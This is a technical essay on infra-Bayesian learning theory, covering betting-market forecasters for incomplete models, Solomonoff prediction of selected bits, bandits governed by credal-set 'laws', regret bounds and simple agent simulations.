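Merging of opinions, which a Bayesian gets when the prior includes the truth, is stronger because it covers the whole future. Suppose that after n bits, a forecaster treats the future even bits as independent and gives each a 1/n chance of being 1. After 1,000 bits, it gives a probability of 0.99 to the next ten even bits all being 0, and this probability keeps rising towards 1. The forecaster meets the theorem's standard, yet it always gives probability zero to the claim that every future even bit is 0, while every distribution in C gives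 that claim probability 1. A learner that has to plan over long stretches would want a stronger guarantee. The theorem lets it choose the rescaling to suit how far ahead it needs to predict, but a different choice can require a different forecaster.

### A forecaster made from bets

The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. Imaginary gamblers see the history and the past forecasts, and each places a bet that may depend on the next forecast. They bet at the forecaster's prices, so every bet is fair according to the forecast. The forecaster must find prices at which the gamblers as a group can't gain, whatever happens next.

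For a single bit, let q be the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the next bit is 0, and suppose that the total number of tickets the gamblers want varies smoothly with q. If supply and demand balance at some price, the forecaster picks that price, and the gamblers' gains and losses cancel out. If the gamblers together want to buy at every price, the forecaster sets q to a dollar, so no ticket can make a profit. If they want to sell at every price, it sets q to zero.

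Suppose that at each even place one gambler buys 10(1 − q) tickets on 0 at price q, and another sells 2 tickets at any price. Supply equals demand at 80 cents. The bit comes up 0 each time, so the seller loses 40 cents to the buyer at each even place. If the seller can afford to lose $4, he runs out of money after ten even places. Only the buyer is then left, and the forecast for 0 rises to 1.

For forecasts about whole infinite sequences, Kosoy uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable prices exist. Kosoy limits what each gambler can lose and gives the gamblers on the list smaller and smaller weights, so that their total possible loss is finite even if there are infinitely many of them. The group never makes a profit, so each gambler's winnings are bounded by what the others can lose.

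Each incomplete model then gets its own gamblers, one for every tolerance 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A gambler bets only when the forecast is further from the model than its tolerance. Because the gambler doesn't know which distribution in the model is true, the bet must have a positive expected gain under all of them. Suppose that a model allows any probability of a 0 from 0.4 to 0.6 and the forecast is 0.7. Selling a ticket that pays $1 on a 0 for 70 cents gains at least 10 cents on average, whichever probability is true. But if the model contained only 0.4 and 0.6, and the forecast were 0.5, buying would lose on average under 0.4 and selling would lose under 0.6, so the gambler would have no suitable bet to move the forecast out of the gap. If the model is convex, a separation theorem guarantees a suitable bet whenever the forecast lies outside it.

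Even a bet with a positive expected gain can lose if the observations are noisy. The gambler therefore takes only bets whose expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before placing new ones. With probability 1, the gambler's debt stays bounded, and if it stakes an unlimited amount in total, it wins an unlimited amount. Unlimited winnings are impossible in this market, so the total stake must be finite. If the forecast kept falling outside the tolerance, the gambler would keep placing bets of at least some fixed size, so the forecast must eventually stay within the tolerance.

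Kosoy took the method from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor's probabilities are also market prices, and no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount. Kosoy replaced the mathematical statements with observations, which may be random, and the finite lists of prices with distributions over infinite sequences. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues had already used a simpler form of the idea, called defensive forecasting, to forecast one bit at a time. Both theories account for a pattern by including a trader or gambler that would profit if the prices did not reflect it. The gambler needs only a reliable bet, so it can exploit the pattern without a complete model of what it is betting on.

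The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation the forecaster would need. The fixed-point argument proves that good prices exist but doesn't give an efficient way to find them. So although the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero is trivial to compute, the theorem doesn't provide a practical learner for every list of such hypotheses.

### Solomonoff induction on selected bits

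The example seems to call for sets of distributions only if single priors fail on it. Solomonoff induction is the natural test, since it is the broadest standard Bayesian scheme. It imagines feeding random bits to a universal computer, and gives a string x the total weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. If the whole string comes from a computable distribution, M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. When the odd bits have no computable source, that guarantee doesn't apply, and Marcus Hutter posed the question of whether M would still learn rules for the other bits.

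Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) answered this question in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, after experts had failed to for six years. The answer depends on whether the predictor is normalised, which usually makes no difference. Some programs print x and then stop or run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). The plain predictor divides M(x0) by M(x), which leaves some probability on the string ending. The normalised predictor, which Solomonoff preferred, divides by M(x0) + M(x1), so its two forecasts add to 1.

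Suppose a computable rule, after each history, either specifies the next bit or abstains. If the rule specifies infinitely many bits of the string and is always right, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit at those places tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. The predictor therefore learns that the even bits are 0, even though no hypothesis in its mixture describes the string.

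Let x be the history just before an even-numbered bit. The proof compares M with m(x), the total weight of programs that print exactly x and stop.

1. A program that goes on to print a 1 breaks the rule there for the first time. A short supervising program can watch it and stop it at that moment, so that together they print exactly x1. M(x1) is therefore at most a constant times m(x1).
2. Flipping the last bit of a finished string takes only a few extra instructions, so m(x1) and m(x0) differ by at most a constant factor.
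3. The predictor's odds on the wrong bit, M(x1)/M(x0), are therefore at most a constant times m(x0)/M(x0). This ratio tends to zero along every infinite string.

Step 3 relies on an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp and three others, which Lattimore and colleagues cited as private communication. Step 1 needs a rule that always returns an answer, because otherwise the supervisor might wait forever to learn whether the rule has been broken. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the result fails for rules without this property.

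The plain predictor M can fail even when each even bit repeats the bit before it. Lattimore and colleagues constructed such a string, on which M infinitely often assigns a large share of its probability to the string ending, so its probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. The failure is mild because that probability never falls below some positive constant. According to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026), the failure probably also depends on which version of M is used.

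Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof of the unpublished result, but they proved in another way that the normalised predictor converges and determined how fast. In the table, the error at a position is the probability the predictor gives the wrong bit, and k is the length in bits of a program for the regularity.

| What the program describes | Sum of squared errors | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
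| The whole string | Bounded | At most k ln 2 plus a constant |
| A rule for selected bits | At most of order k⁴ · 2^(2k) | Can exceed any limit |
| A fast classifier of arbitrary inputs | At most of order k³ (log k)⁴ | Can exceed any limit |

The errors 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on show how both columns can hold at once, since their squares add up to about 1.64 while the errors themselves have no finite total. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the total error can grow without limit on strings with zeros at even places, the pattern in this section. For arbitrarily large N, some string of this form with length N has a total error at least of order log N/(log log N)². This growth is slow, but it rules out the bound that Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, a total error proportional to the length of the rule.

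The classifier in the last row has to label inputs from any source. For example, telling black-and-white films from colour ones is simple, but a realistic distribution over films would be extremely complicated, and it isn't even clear what it would be. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also point to a variant called online algorithmic probability, in which the inputs come from outside, the predictor predicts only the labels, and the total error stays bounded. Having to forecast the inputs as well hurts the ordinary predictor, much as the guess about odd bits hurt the mixture of two hypotheses, although here it only slows the predictor down.

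### Rules that hold only with some probability

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule is noisy. Suppose each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, regardless of the earlier bits, and the odd bits are still arbitrary. The supervising program no longer works, because a 1 in an even position doesn't break the rule. Lattimore and colleagues expected a proof to need a different approach.

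In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) answers the question for a predictor related to Solomonoff's. This predictor uses a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that let Ann and Ben hold true beliefs about each other. The predictor's hypothesis class contains everything that a program with access to the oracle can compute, including the predictor's own forecasts.

Kusum considers partial hypotheses that give a computable lower and upper limit for the probability of a 1 after each history. For strict zeros at even places, both limits are 0 there, and they are 0 and 1 at odd places. For the noisy rule, both limits are 0.1 at even places. Let d_t be the distance from the forecast at place t to the permitted interval. Under every distribution that respects the limits,

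$$2\,E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2}\Big]\le (K+c)\ln 2$$

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on them. If K + c is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss their interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over the whole infinite string. The misses therefore die out, and at places where the two limits coincide, the forecast converges to the exact probability.

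The proof uses the copying device from the repaired mixture. The comparison hypothesis repeats the predictor's forecast when that forecast lies inside the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearest end. It can gain on the predictor only when the forecast lies outside the interval, and its total gain is bounded because it belongs to the predictor's own class. This argument doesn't work for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. A program can compute guesses that converge to that predictor's forecasts, but not the forecasts themselves, so a hypothesis that copies them falls outside the predictor's class. Kusum states that the result doesn't settle the noisy case for the ordinary predictor, so that case remains open.

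These results weaken one argument for sets of priors. With a reflective oracle, a single prior learns every regularity of this type, with an explicit error bound that Kosoy's theorem lacks. A Bayesian can therefore learn part of the truth without knowing all of it, but the definition of a Bayesian mixture doesn't guarantee this. The two-hypothesis mixture failed on a very simple rule, and the plain Solomonoff predictor failed on repeated bits. The normalised predictor needed its own proof for strict rules, and there is still no proof for noisy ones. In Kosoy's approach, the rule itself is the hypothesis, so a single theorem covers every convex set on the list, whether it concerns strict rules, noisy rules or readings from a faulty sensor.

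The choice of list also matters less here than the choice of interval did for the two farmers. A list can be countably infinite, so it can include every rule of these kinds that a program can compute. Two learners whose lists both contain the rule of zeros will eventually agree about the even bits, whatever else they consider. One may learn this more slowly than the other, and they may never agree about the odd bits.

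At the odd places, Kosoy's forecaster and Kusum's predictor both announce an exact probability, though the rule doesn't support any particular number. Kusum proves that the predictor is calibrated on every string, which means roughly that among the places where it gives a 1 a probability near 0.7, about 70 percent are 1s. But an opponent who controls the odd bits can always produce the less likely bit. The forecasts then cluster around 1/2 and are well calibrated, yet a learner that buys tickets at those prices, on whichever side the opponent offers, loses about 50 cents each time. An agent that keeps the whole set C and applies the maxmin rule pays a dollar for a ticket on 0 at even places and buys nothing at odd ones.

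## Slot machines with uncertain odds: laws in place of complete environments

A gambler at a row of slot machines sees only the result of the machine she plays, so her choices affect what she can learn, unlike those of a learner that sees every bit of a string whatever it forecasts. Researchers call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine's old nickname, and each machine an arm. In each round the gambler pulls one arm, which pays a dollar or nothing.

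In the textbook version, each arm pays with a fixed probability. Suppose instead that the casino can change the odds at any time, for reasons the gambler can't observe, and may respond to how she has played. A complete environment would have to specify the odds of every arm after every possible history. She may still learn something simpler, such as that one arm's chance of paying never drops below 0.6.

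### From environments to laws

A single credal set can't express that regularity, because the probability of a history depends on which arms the gambler pulls. A law is a function Λ that assigns a credal set Λ(π) to each policy π. This set contains every distribution over histories of actions and observations that is possible under the law when the agent follows π. The 2020 posts called laws "belief functions". An environment is the special case in which each Λ(π) contains exactly one distribution.

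The simplest laws for slot machines give each arm its own credal set over outcomes. When a pull has only two outcomes, this set is an interval for the chance of a payout. On each pull, the chance may lie anywhere in the arm's interval and may depend on everything that has happened so far. Λ(π) contains every distribution over histories that can arise in this way when the gambler follows π.

Let r₁, …, r_T be the payouts over T rounds. The value of a policy under a law is its average payout in the worst case:

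$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{\mu\in\Lambda(\pi)}E_\mu\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

Murphy knows the policy when he picks μ. He may therefore be generous at first in order to mislead the gambler, if that lowers her total in the end. The regret of π under the law is the difference between the best available value and the value of π:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\Lambda(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\Lambda(\pi')-V_\Lambda(\pi)$$

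A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each T, whose regret tends to zero under every law in the class as T grows. The policies cannot depend on which law is true.

A law is true whenever the actual odds stay within its sets, so many laws can be true at once. An arm that always pays with a chance of 0.7 satisfies "at least 0.6", "at least 0.5" and "between 0.65 and 0.9". By contrast, two different environments can't both be true, so evidence for one that gives the arm a chance of 0.6 counts against one that gives it 0.7. A gambler who uses laws only needs to do about as well as the most useful true law guarantees, and doesn't have to work out which of them is the correct description.

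### Two laws for two arms

Suppose there are two arms and the gambler considers two laws. Under law A, arm 1 pays with a chance of at least 0.6 in every round, and arm 2 may do anything. Under law B, arm 2 pays with a chance of at least 0.4, and arm 1 may do anything. The best policy under A is to pull arm 1 every time, with a value of 0.6, and the best under B is to pull arm 2 every time, with a value of 0.4.

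Both laws may hold while the odds change unpredictably, in which case no environment with fixed odds describes the casino. For example, arm 1's chance might drift between 0.6 and 0.9, while arm 2's jumps between 0.4 and 1 whenever the gambler changes arms.

Suppose a learner's regret tends to zero under both laws. If A is true, the actual environment is one of those Murphy could have chosen under A, so the learner's expected average payout is at least its worst-case value under A. That value is 0.6 minus the learner's regret under A, so the expected average is at least about 0.6 once that regret is small, whether or not B is also true. If only B is true, the same argument gives at least about 0.4.

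To show that such a learner exists, let the gambler start by trusting A and pulling arm 1. After n pulls, she compares her average payout with 0.6. If the average is below

$$0.6-\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}$$

she discards A and pulls arm 2 from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, this rule can't discard A before the 26th pull, because the threshold is negative until then.

If A is true, every pull of arm 1 pays with probability at least 0.6, whatever happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality needs only this condition, not independent pulls or constant odds. It implies that the gambler discards A by mistake with probability at most 1/T. As long as she keeps A, her average is above the threshold, so her total is at most about √(T ln T) dollars short of 0.6T.

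If A is false, she may waste some time on arm 1, but she can't fall far behind the 40 cents per round that B guarantees. She leaves arm 1 as soon as her average is clearly below 60 cents, and until then she has usually averaged more than 40. At worst, the experiment leaves her about 12 dollars behind in a game of 10,000 rounds.

| Rounds | Average payout if A is true | Average payout if only B is true |
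|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At least 0.57 | At least 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | At least 0.596 | At least 0.396 |

An arm can mislead this gambler only by paying out well first. Suppose that in a game of 10,000 rounds, arm 1 pays out with probability 0.9 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.3 afterwards. She stays for about 1,500 of the bad rounds, but her average payoff is still about 0.54 when she leaves.

The same argument works for any finite list of laws of this kind. Like the players in the prisoner's dilemma, the gambler tries the most valuable laws first and discards a law when her payouts fall too far short of its value. With K laws, her total shortfall is at most about √(KT ln T). An infinite list is also learnable, because she can use the first K laws and let K grow slowly with T.

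A gambler can have vanishing regret under every law on her list and still miss the better arm. If arm 2 always pays with probability 0.9, this gambler stays with arm 1 at 0.6, because neither law gives her a reason to switch. She would need another law under which arm 2 pays with probability at least 0.9.

She may also need combinations of laws. Suppose a machine shows a cherry, a lemon or a plum and pays only for the cherry. One law says the chance of a lemon is at most 0.5, and another says the chance of a plum is at most 0.3. If both are true, the chance of a cherry is at least 0.2. But each law alone allows a machine that never shows a cherry, so a gambler with low regret under each might settle for a neighbouring arm that pays with a chance of 0.1. To be sure of 0.2, she has to add the combined law to her list.

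With only a few arms, older methods already achieve this. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, where the odds can change arbitrarily from round to round, earn nearly as much as the best single arm in hindsight. For a fixed number of arms, the total shortfall grows like √T. Since arm 1 earns at least 0.6 on average whenever A is true, such an algorithm earns nearly that much without a list of laws. Laws become useful when there are too many arms to try one by one, or when a pull affects what later pulls can earn.

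### Laws with states

Suppose arm 2 pays out with probability at least 0.9 if the gambler pulled arm 1 in the round before, and she knows nothing about the odds of any other pull. Alternating between the arms then guarantees an average of 0.45 per round, while pulling the same arm every time guarantees nothing. The law has two states, primed and unprimed, and her last pull determines which one the machine is in. To learn this law, she has to compare whole policies instead of single arms.

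More generally, a law can have a finite number of hidden states, with a credal set of probability distributions over next states for each state and action. Murphy chooses from this set in every round, and the agent sees an observation that depends on the new state. Kosoy proved that a class of such laws is learnable if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that is certain to get from one to the other whatever Murphy does. Under this condition, a long experiment with the wrong policy does no permanent harm.

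Without this condition, learning can be impossible even for complete environments. Suppose that in one casino, choosing arm 1 first makes every later pull pay and choosing arm 2 first makes every later pull fail, while in another casino the effects are reversed. However the gambler chooses her first arm, even at random, in at least one of the casinos she has at least a one in two chance that every later pull will fail. Infra-Bayesian agents handle such traps no better than Bayesian agents do.

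### Too many arms to try

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), proves regret bounds for problems with a continuum of options, where it is impossible to try them all. In one example, residents of a neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes at traffic lights. Each day the city chooses how long each light stays red and green, and it wants to minimise the total time drivers spend waiting.

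The law in this example fixes the expected number of outings from the neighbourhood and the expected traffic on the crossing road. It doesn't specify how the outings divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films and even the traffic lights. The city can estimate both expected values from daily counts. Murphy would send everyone down whichever route had the longer average wait, so the best cautious plan gives both junctions the same timings.

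Standard bandit theory doesn't cover this problem, because the odds aren't fixed and a small change in the lights might make drivers switch routes abruptly. Kosoy's theorem covers it under four assumptions:

- Each credal set constrains only the average outcome, such as average traffic, and not the rest of the distribution.
- The constraints are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it.
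- A finite list of unknown numbers determines the law, and the equations depend linearly on these numbers.

The algorithm keeps a set of laws that fit the data so far. It picks the law with the highest guaranteed value and repeats the arm that is best under it until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set. Like the gambler who tried A before B, it is optimistic about which law holds, even though it evaluates each law by its worst case. If the chosen law is wrong, the disappointing results rule it out.

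Let d be the number of dimensions of the space of laws and w the number of independent equations. If the range of rewards is fixed, the total regret over N rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,d^{2}\,w^{5/6}}{s}\sqrt{N}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N. R measures the scale of the equations. The number s is the sine of the smallest angle, roughly speaking, at which a credal set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes. If this angle is small, a slight error about the law can greatly change which outcomes it allows. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, because the algorithm only ever pulls arms that are best under some law.

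If the laws are also separated by a positive gap, the regret grows only logarithmically in N. The gap condition requires that, for any two laws, if following the more optimistic one would lead to a bad choice under the other, their predictions for the chosen arm differ by at least some fixed amount, so the data soon distinguish them. Kosoy also proved lower bounds in which the regret depends on d, R and s, so no analysis could remove any of these quantities entirely.

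The second assumption excludes laws A and B, which are inequalities. If the payout is the only thing the gambler sees, an equation about its average either fixes it exactly or leaves it completely free. Kosoy wrote that simple laws consisting of an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds, and she constructed a family of laws that approach inequalities in D dimensions. As they get closer, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

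$$N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$$

which is N^0.8 for D = 11 and N^0.9 for D = 21. A disappointing result in this family rules out only laws that resemble the one just tried, and the number of dissimilar laws grows very quickly with the dimension. The obstacle doesn't affect the gambler with two arms, who needs only one experiment. But it is a serious limitation for infra-Bayesianism, because "at least this much" is a natural form for partial knowledge to take.

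### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, allowed arbitrary convex sets and asked which classes of laws an agent can learn. They extended a theory that Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for complete environments. The theory's central quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how hard it is to earn high rewards and gather information at the same time.

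In each round, the learner has a forecast of what every arm would produce. A law conflicts with the forecast for an arm if the forecast lies outside the law's credal set. The learner wants to choose arms so that, for every law in the class, either her forecast reward is close to the law's guaranteed value or the pull is likely to reveal a conflict. The coefficient is roughly the largest shortfall in reward she can't avoid under laws whose average conflict with the forecast is at most ε². If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and the forecasts are good enough, total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. If it shrinks like √ε, regret grows at most like T^(3/4).

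If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep its regret below T^q on every law, for any q less than 1. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds don't match, though. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, their lower bound is about √T, so the true rate could be anywhere from √T to T^(3/4).

The forecasts come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 theorem on incomplete models, with one bettor for each law. With K laws, the total conflict with any true law is at most ln(2K/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 laws and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12, however many rounds there are. Adding combined laws to a short list therefore raises the limit only modestly. Ten laws have at most 1,023 combinations, counting single laws, and including them all raises the limit from about 7.6 to 12.2 for the same δ.

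A forecast can be consistent with a true law and still overestimate the reward. In Appel and Kosoy's example, an arm reliably returns 0.8, the law is that it returns at least 0.7, and a learner keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never conflicts with the law, but the learner gets less than it forecast on every pull. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts are too high. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't need this bettor, because an accurate forecast of the outcome also gives the right expected reward.

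For the linear laws of the 2024 thesis, the new method reduces the factor d² to d, which matches the classical theory of linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy also applied it to tasks that unfold in episodes, where the learner chooses a policy for the whole episode and Murphy chooses among the allowed transitions at every step. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is of order

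$$H\sqrt{S^{3}AT}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are many episodes. Every episode begins in the same state, so a mistake in one can't trap the learner in the next.

In this setting, measuring regret against the law's worst-case value has a clear advantage over measuring it against the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against the worst-case value avoids this growth, but it is a weaker standard, because a learner can have no regret under every law on its list and still miss large gains that none of those laws guarantees.

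Neither paper provides an efficient general algorithm. Kosoy's thesis doesn't consider computing time, and Appel and Kosoy say that their method for episodes isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm with a feasible running time can achieve regret of order √T in the episodic setting. This matters because the argument for laws began with agents that lack the computing power to run a complete model. The bounds show that partial hypotheses can be learned from few observations, but they don't yet show that an agent with limited computing power can learn them.

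*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related prediction problem in which the learner can answer with several labels at once. An answer is correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. If the true hypothesis allows rain or cloud today, "rain or cloud" is correct, but adding "snow" makes it wrong, so the learner can't avoid mistakes just by naming every possibility. Kosoy proved that, for any class of partial hypotheses, the best possible bound on mistakes in N rounds is either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the last case, the class is impossible to learn in this sense.

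### Simulations with ready-made sets

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only small problems without changing states. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, and on four pairs of slot machines it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian. (They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor anticipates the agent's choice.)

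In the first experiment with Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2 because its worst-case probability of paying out is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents, each certain of one extreme combination of odds. An agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, it falls short of the better arm by 0.5 per round. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest shortfall is 0.3, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed odds would also choose arm 2, since the average chances are 0.5 and 0.6. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore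 does better only than Bayesians with a much less sensible prior.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly. They measure regret against the best arm in the true environment. If regret is instead measured against the law's worst-case value, always pulling arm 2 has no regret.

The agent also never learns from its results. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive. However, this rigidity comes from the agent having only one law, not from the maxmin rule. If the agent also considered law A, it could try arm 1 first and return to arm 2 if the payouts fell short. This would put at most about 12 dollars of its guaranteed income at risk over 10,000 rounds, as in the earlier calculation. If arm 1 kept paying with a chance of 0.7 and arm 2 with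 a chance of 0.4, the agent would gain about 3,000 dollars.

The second experiment includes a trap. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to that, and uses ordinary probabilities only for which arm pays more often.

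| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

A greedy agent always pulls the arm it currently expects to be best. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it. This barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

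The regrets imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trapped arm had a 1 percent chance of disaster per pull. That arm's expected payout was therefore 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of it added 9.6 to the regret. The median of 9.6 means that in a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once and then avoided it.

The agent did so by preferring whichever arm seemed to pay less often. For either arm, a risky world is at least as bad as a safe one, so the agent behaves much like a Bayesian who is certain that the world is risky, which is why it matches the Bayesian with the correct prior of 0.99. In a safe world, the same caution made it pull the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a typical run, so its median regret was 39.6.

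The Bayesian with the wrong prior did so badly only because its prior was very wrong. For an agent that knows which arm pays more often, that arm has the higher expected payout only when the probability of a risky world is below 4 percent. An agent that put this probability at 10 percent when nearly all worlds were risky would have been far too optimistic, but it would still have avoided the trap once it had identified the arms. The experiment therefore supports only the limited conclusion that leaving open whether the world is risky protects an agent against a prior that greatly underestimates a rare disaster, but considerably reduces its payout when the world is safe.

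The problem was also realizable, since the Bayesian's hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, and even the wrong prior gave the truth a weight of 1 percent. The results are consistent with an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first disaster and then avoids it. Such an agent would have a disaster in about 63 percent of 100-round runs, close to the observed 65 percent. The Bayesian failed because its prior gave the truth too little weight for such a short run, not because its hypotheses left the truth out.

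Aryal and colleagues gave the agent its set of priors in both experiments, choosing the two intervals for the first and the division into safe and risky worlds for the second. Their simulations test how an agent uses a set of priors, but not whether an agent that can't model its whole world would arrive at that set.

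## The hot stove: whether knowing one true law protects the agent

The usual example of learning with laws is a hot stove. A person who has learned that the stove burns stops touching it, however little she knows about the rest of the world, and an infra-Bayesian agent should do the same. But the theorems guarantee only low regret, which doesn't imply that the agent avoids the stove. David Matolcsi (2023), who studied the theory under Kosoy, examined the connection through a series of small games in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

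His agents live forever but discount the future. A loss t rounds ahead counts γ^t times as much as a loss now, where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1. An agent therefore has an effective lifespan of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. In this setting, learning a class means that regret vanishes as γ tends to 1.

### Low regret and absurd behaviour

In the first game, action X has a loss of 0 and action Y a loss of 1. Each round the agent also sees a bit, which doesn't affect its losses, so it should always play X. Suppose its class contains only slot machines with fixed odds. One policy plays Y as long as the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to X at the first exception. If the bits are fair coin flips, this policy plays Y for two rounds on average, and no fixed odds raise the average above 2.2. With a lifespan of 1,000 rounds, its regret is about 0.002, so by the standard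 definition it has learned the class. But if the bits always alternate, it plays Y forever.

A little noise in the bits doesn't help the agent. Matolcsi describes a more tolerant policy that plays Y after n rounds if the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n bits match the bit before them. Slot machines with fixed odds almost never produce such a history for long either.

Enlarging the class to include all environments with finitely many hidden states removes this flaw, because one of them alternates and a policy with low regret in that environment can't keep playing Y. But a policy can have the same flaw on another sequence, such as the one with a 1 at every square-free index and a 0 elsewhere. A number is square-free if no perfect square except 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1110 1110 0110. No environment with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence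 for long, so a policy that plays Y whenever it sees the sequence still has low regret on the whole class.

Matolcsi admits that such a policy is contrived, and wonders why anyone would end up with an agent that has this one flaw. But he is arguing against the hope that low regret inside the class guarantees sensible behaviour outside it, and one counterexample refutes that. He explains that the choice of sequence matters because the agent would almost never meet a purely random trigger, whereas the square-free numbers could come from some regular process in the world. The agent thinks them nearly impossible only because its class leaves that process out.

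Bayes-optimal policies, which minimise expected loss under a prior, do better in one respect. They never choose an action if another would give a lower loss whatever the agent observes, because switching to the other action would lower the expected loss. This holds if the agent's actions have no effect on its observations under any of the hypotheses, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability.

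The guarantee lapses once the class includes hypotheses in which actions matter. In another of the games, Y again costs 1, each 1 among the bits costs 10, and the agent's actions have no effect on the bits. The bits spell out a message in Morse code: if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 rounds of 0s. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message apologises and makes the same offer for round 10,000. An agent whose prior favours hypotheses with honest messages, and considers Morse code very unlikely otherwise, can give each new promise a probability of at least 1/2. At round t it then pays 1 for an even chance of gaining 10 at round 10t, which seems worthwhile as long as

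$$5\,\gamma^{9t}>1$$

This holds for about the first 18 percent of its lifespan. None of the hypotheses contains a permanent trap, and the class is learnable, but it doesn't include the environment that sends false messages.

### How much a law rules out

In the first game, a single law is enough to prevent the flaw. If the agent's class includes the law that allows anything, Murphy can produce the alternating bits, and an agent with the flaw then loses 1 per round, while always playing X would lose nothing. Low regret under this one law therefore rules out the flaw for every sequence. A Bayesian has no equivalent hypothesis. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out, no-free-lunch theorems prevent a Bayesian learner from treating every environment as possible.

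The protection weakens when the agent also cares about things it can't control. Matolcsi tests laws with the losses of the Morse game, where each 1 adds a loss of 10. Under the law that allows anything, Murphy can inflict a loss of 10 per round by showing only 1s. Alternating bits would inflict only 5 per round, plus 1 for playing Y, so Murphy has no reason to produce them. Low regret therefore no longer rules out the flaw.

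Laws that give an interval for the chance of a 1 don't help. If the upper end is below 0.99, the bits will alternate for at most 200 rounds on average, which is negligible in a long life. If it is 0.99 or more, Murphy can inflict at least 9.9 per round by showing 1s as often as the law allows, so again Murphy gains nothing from alternation.

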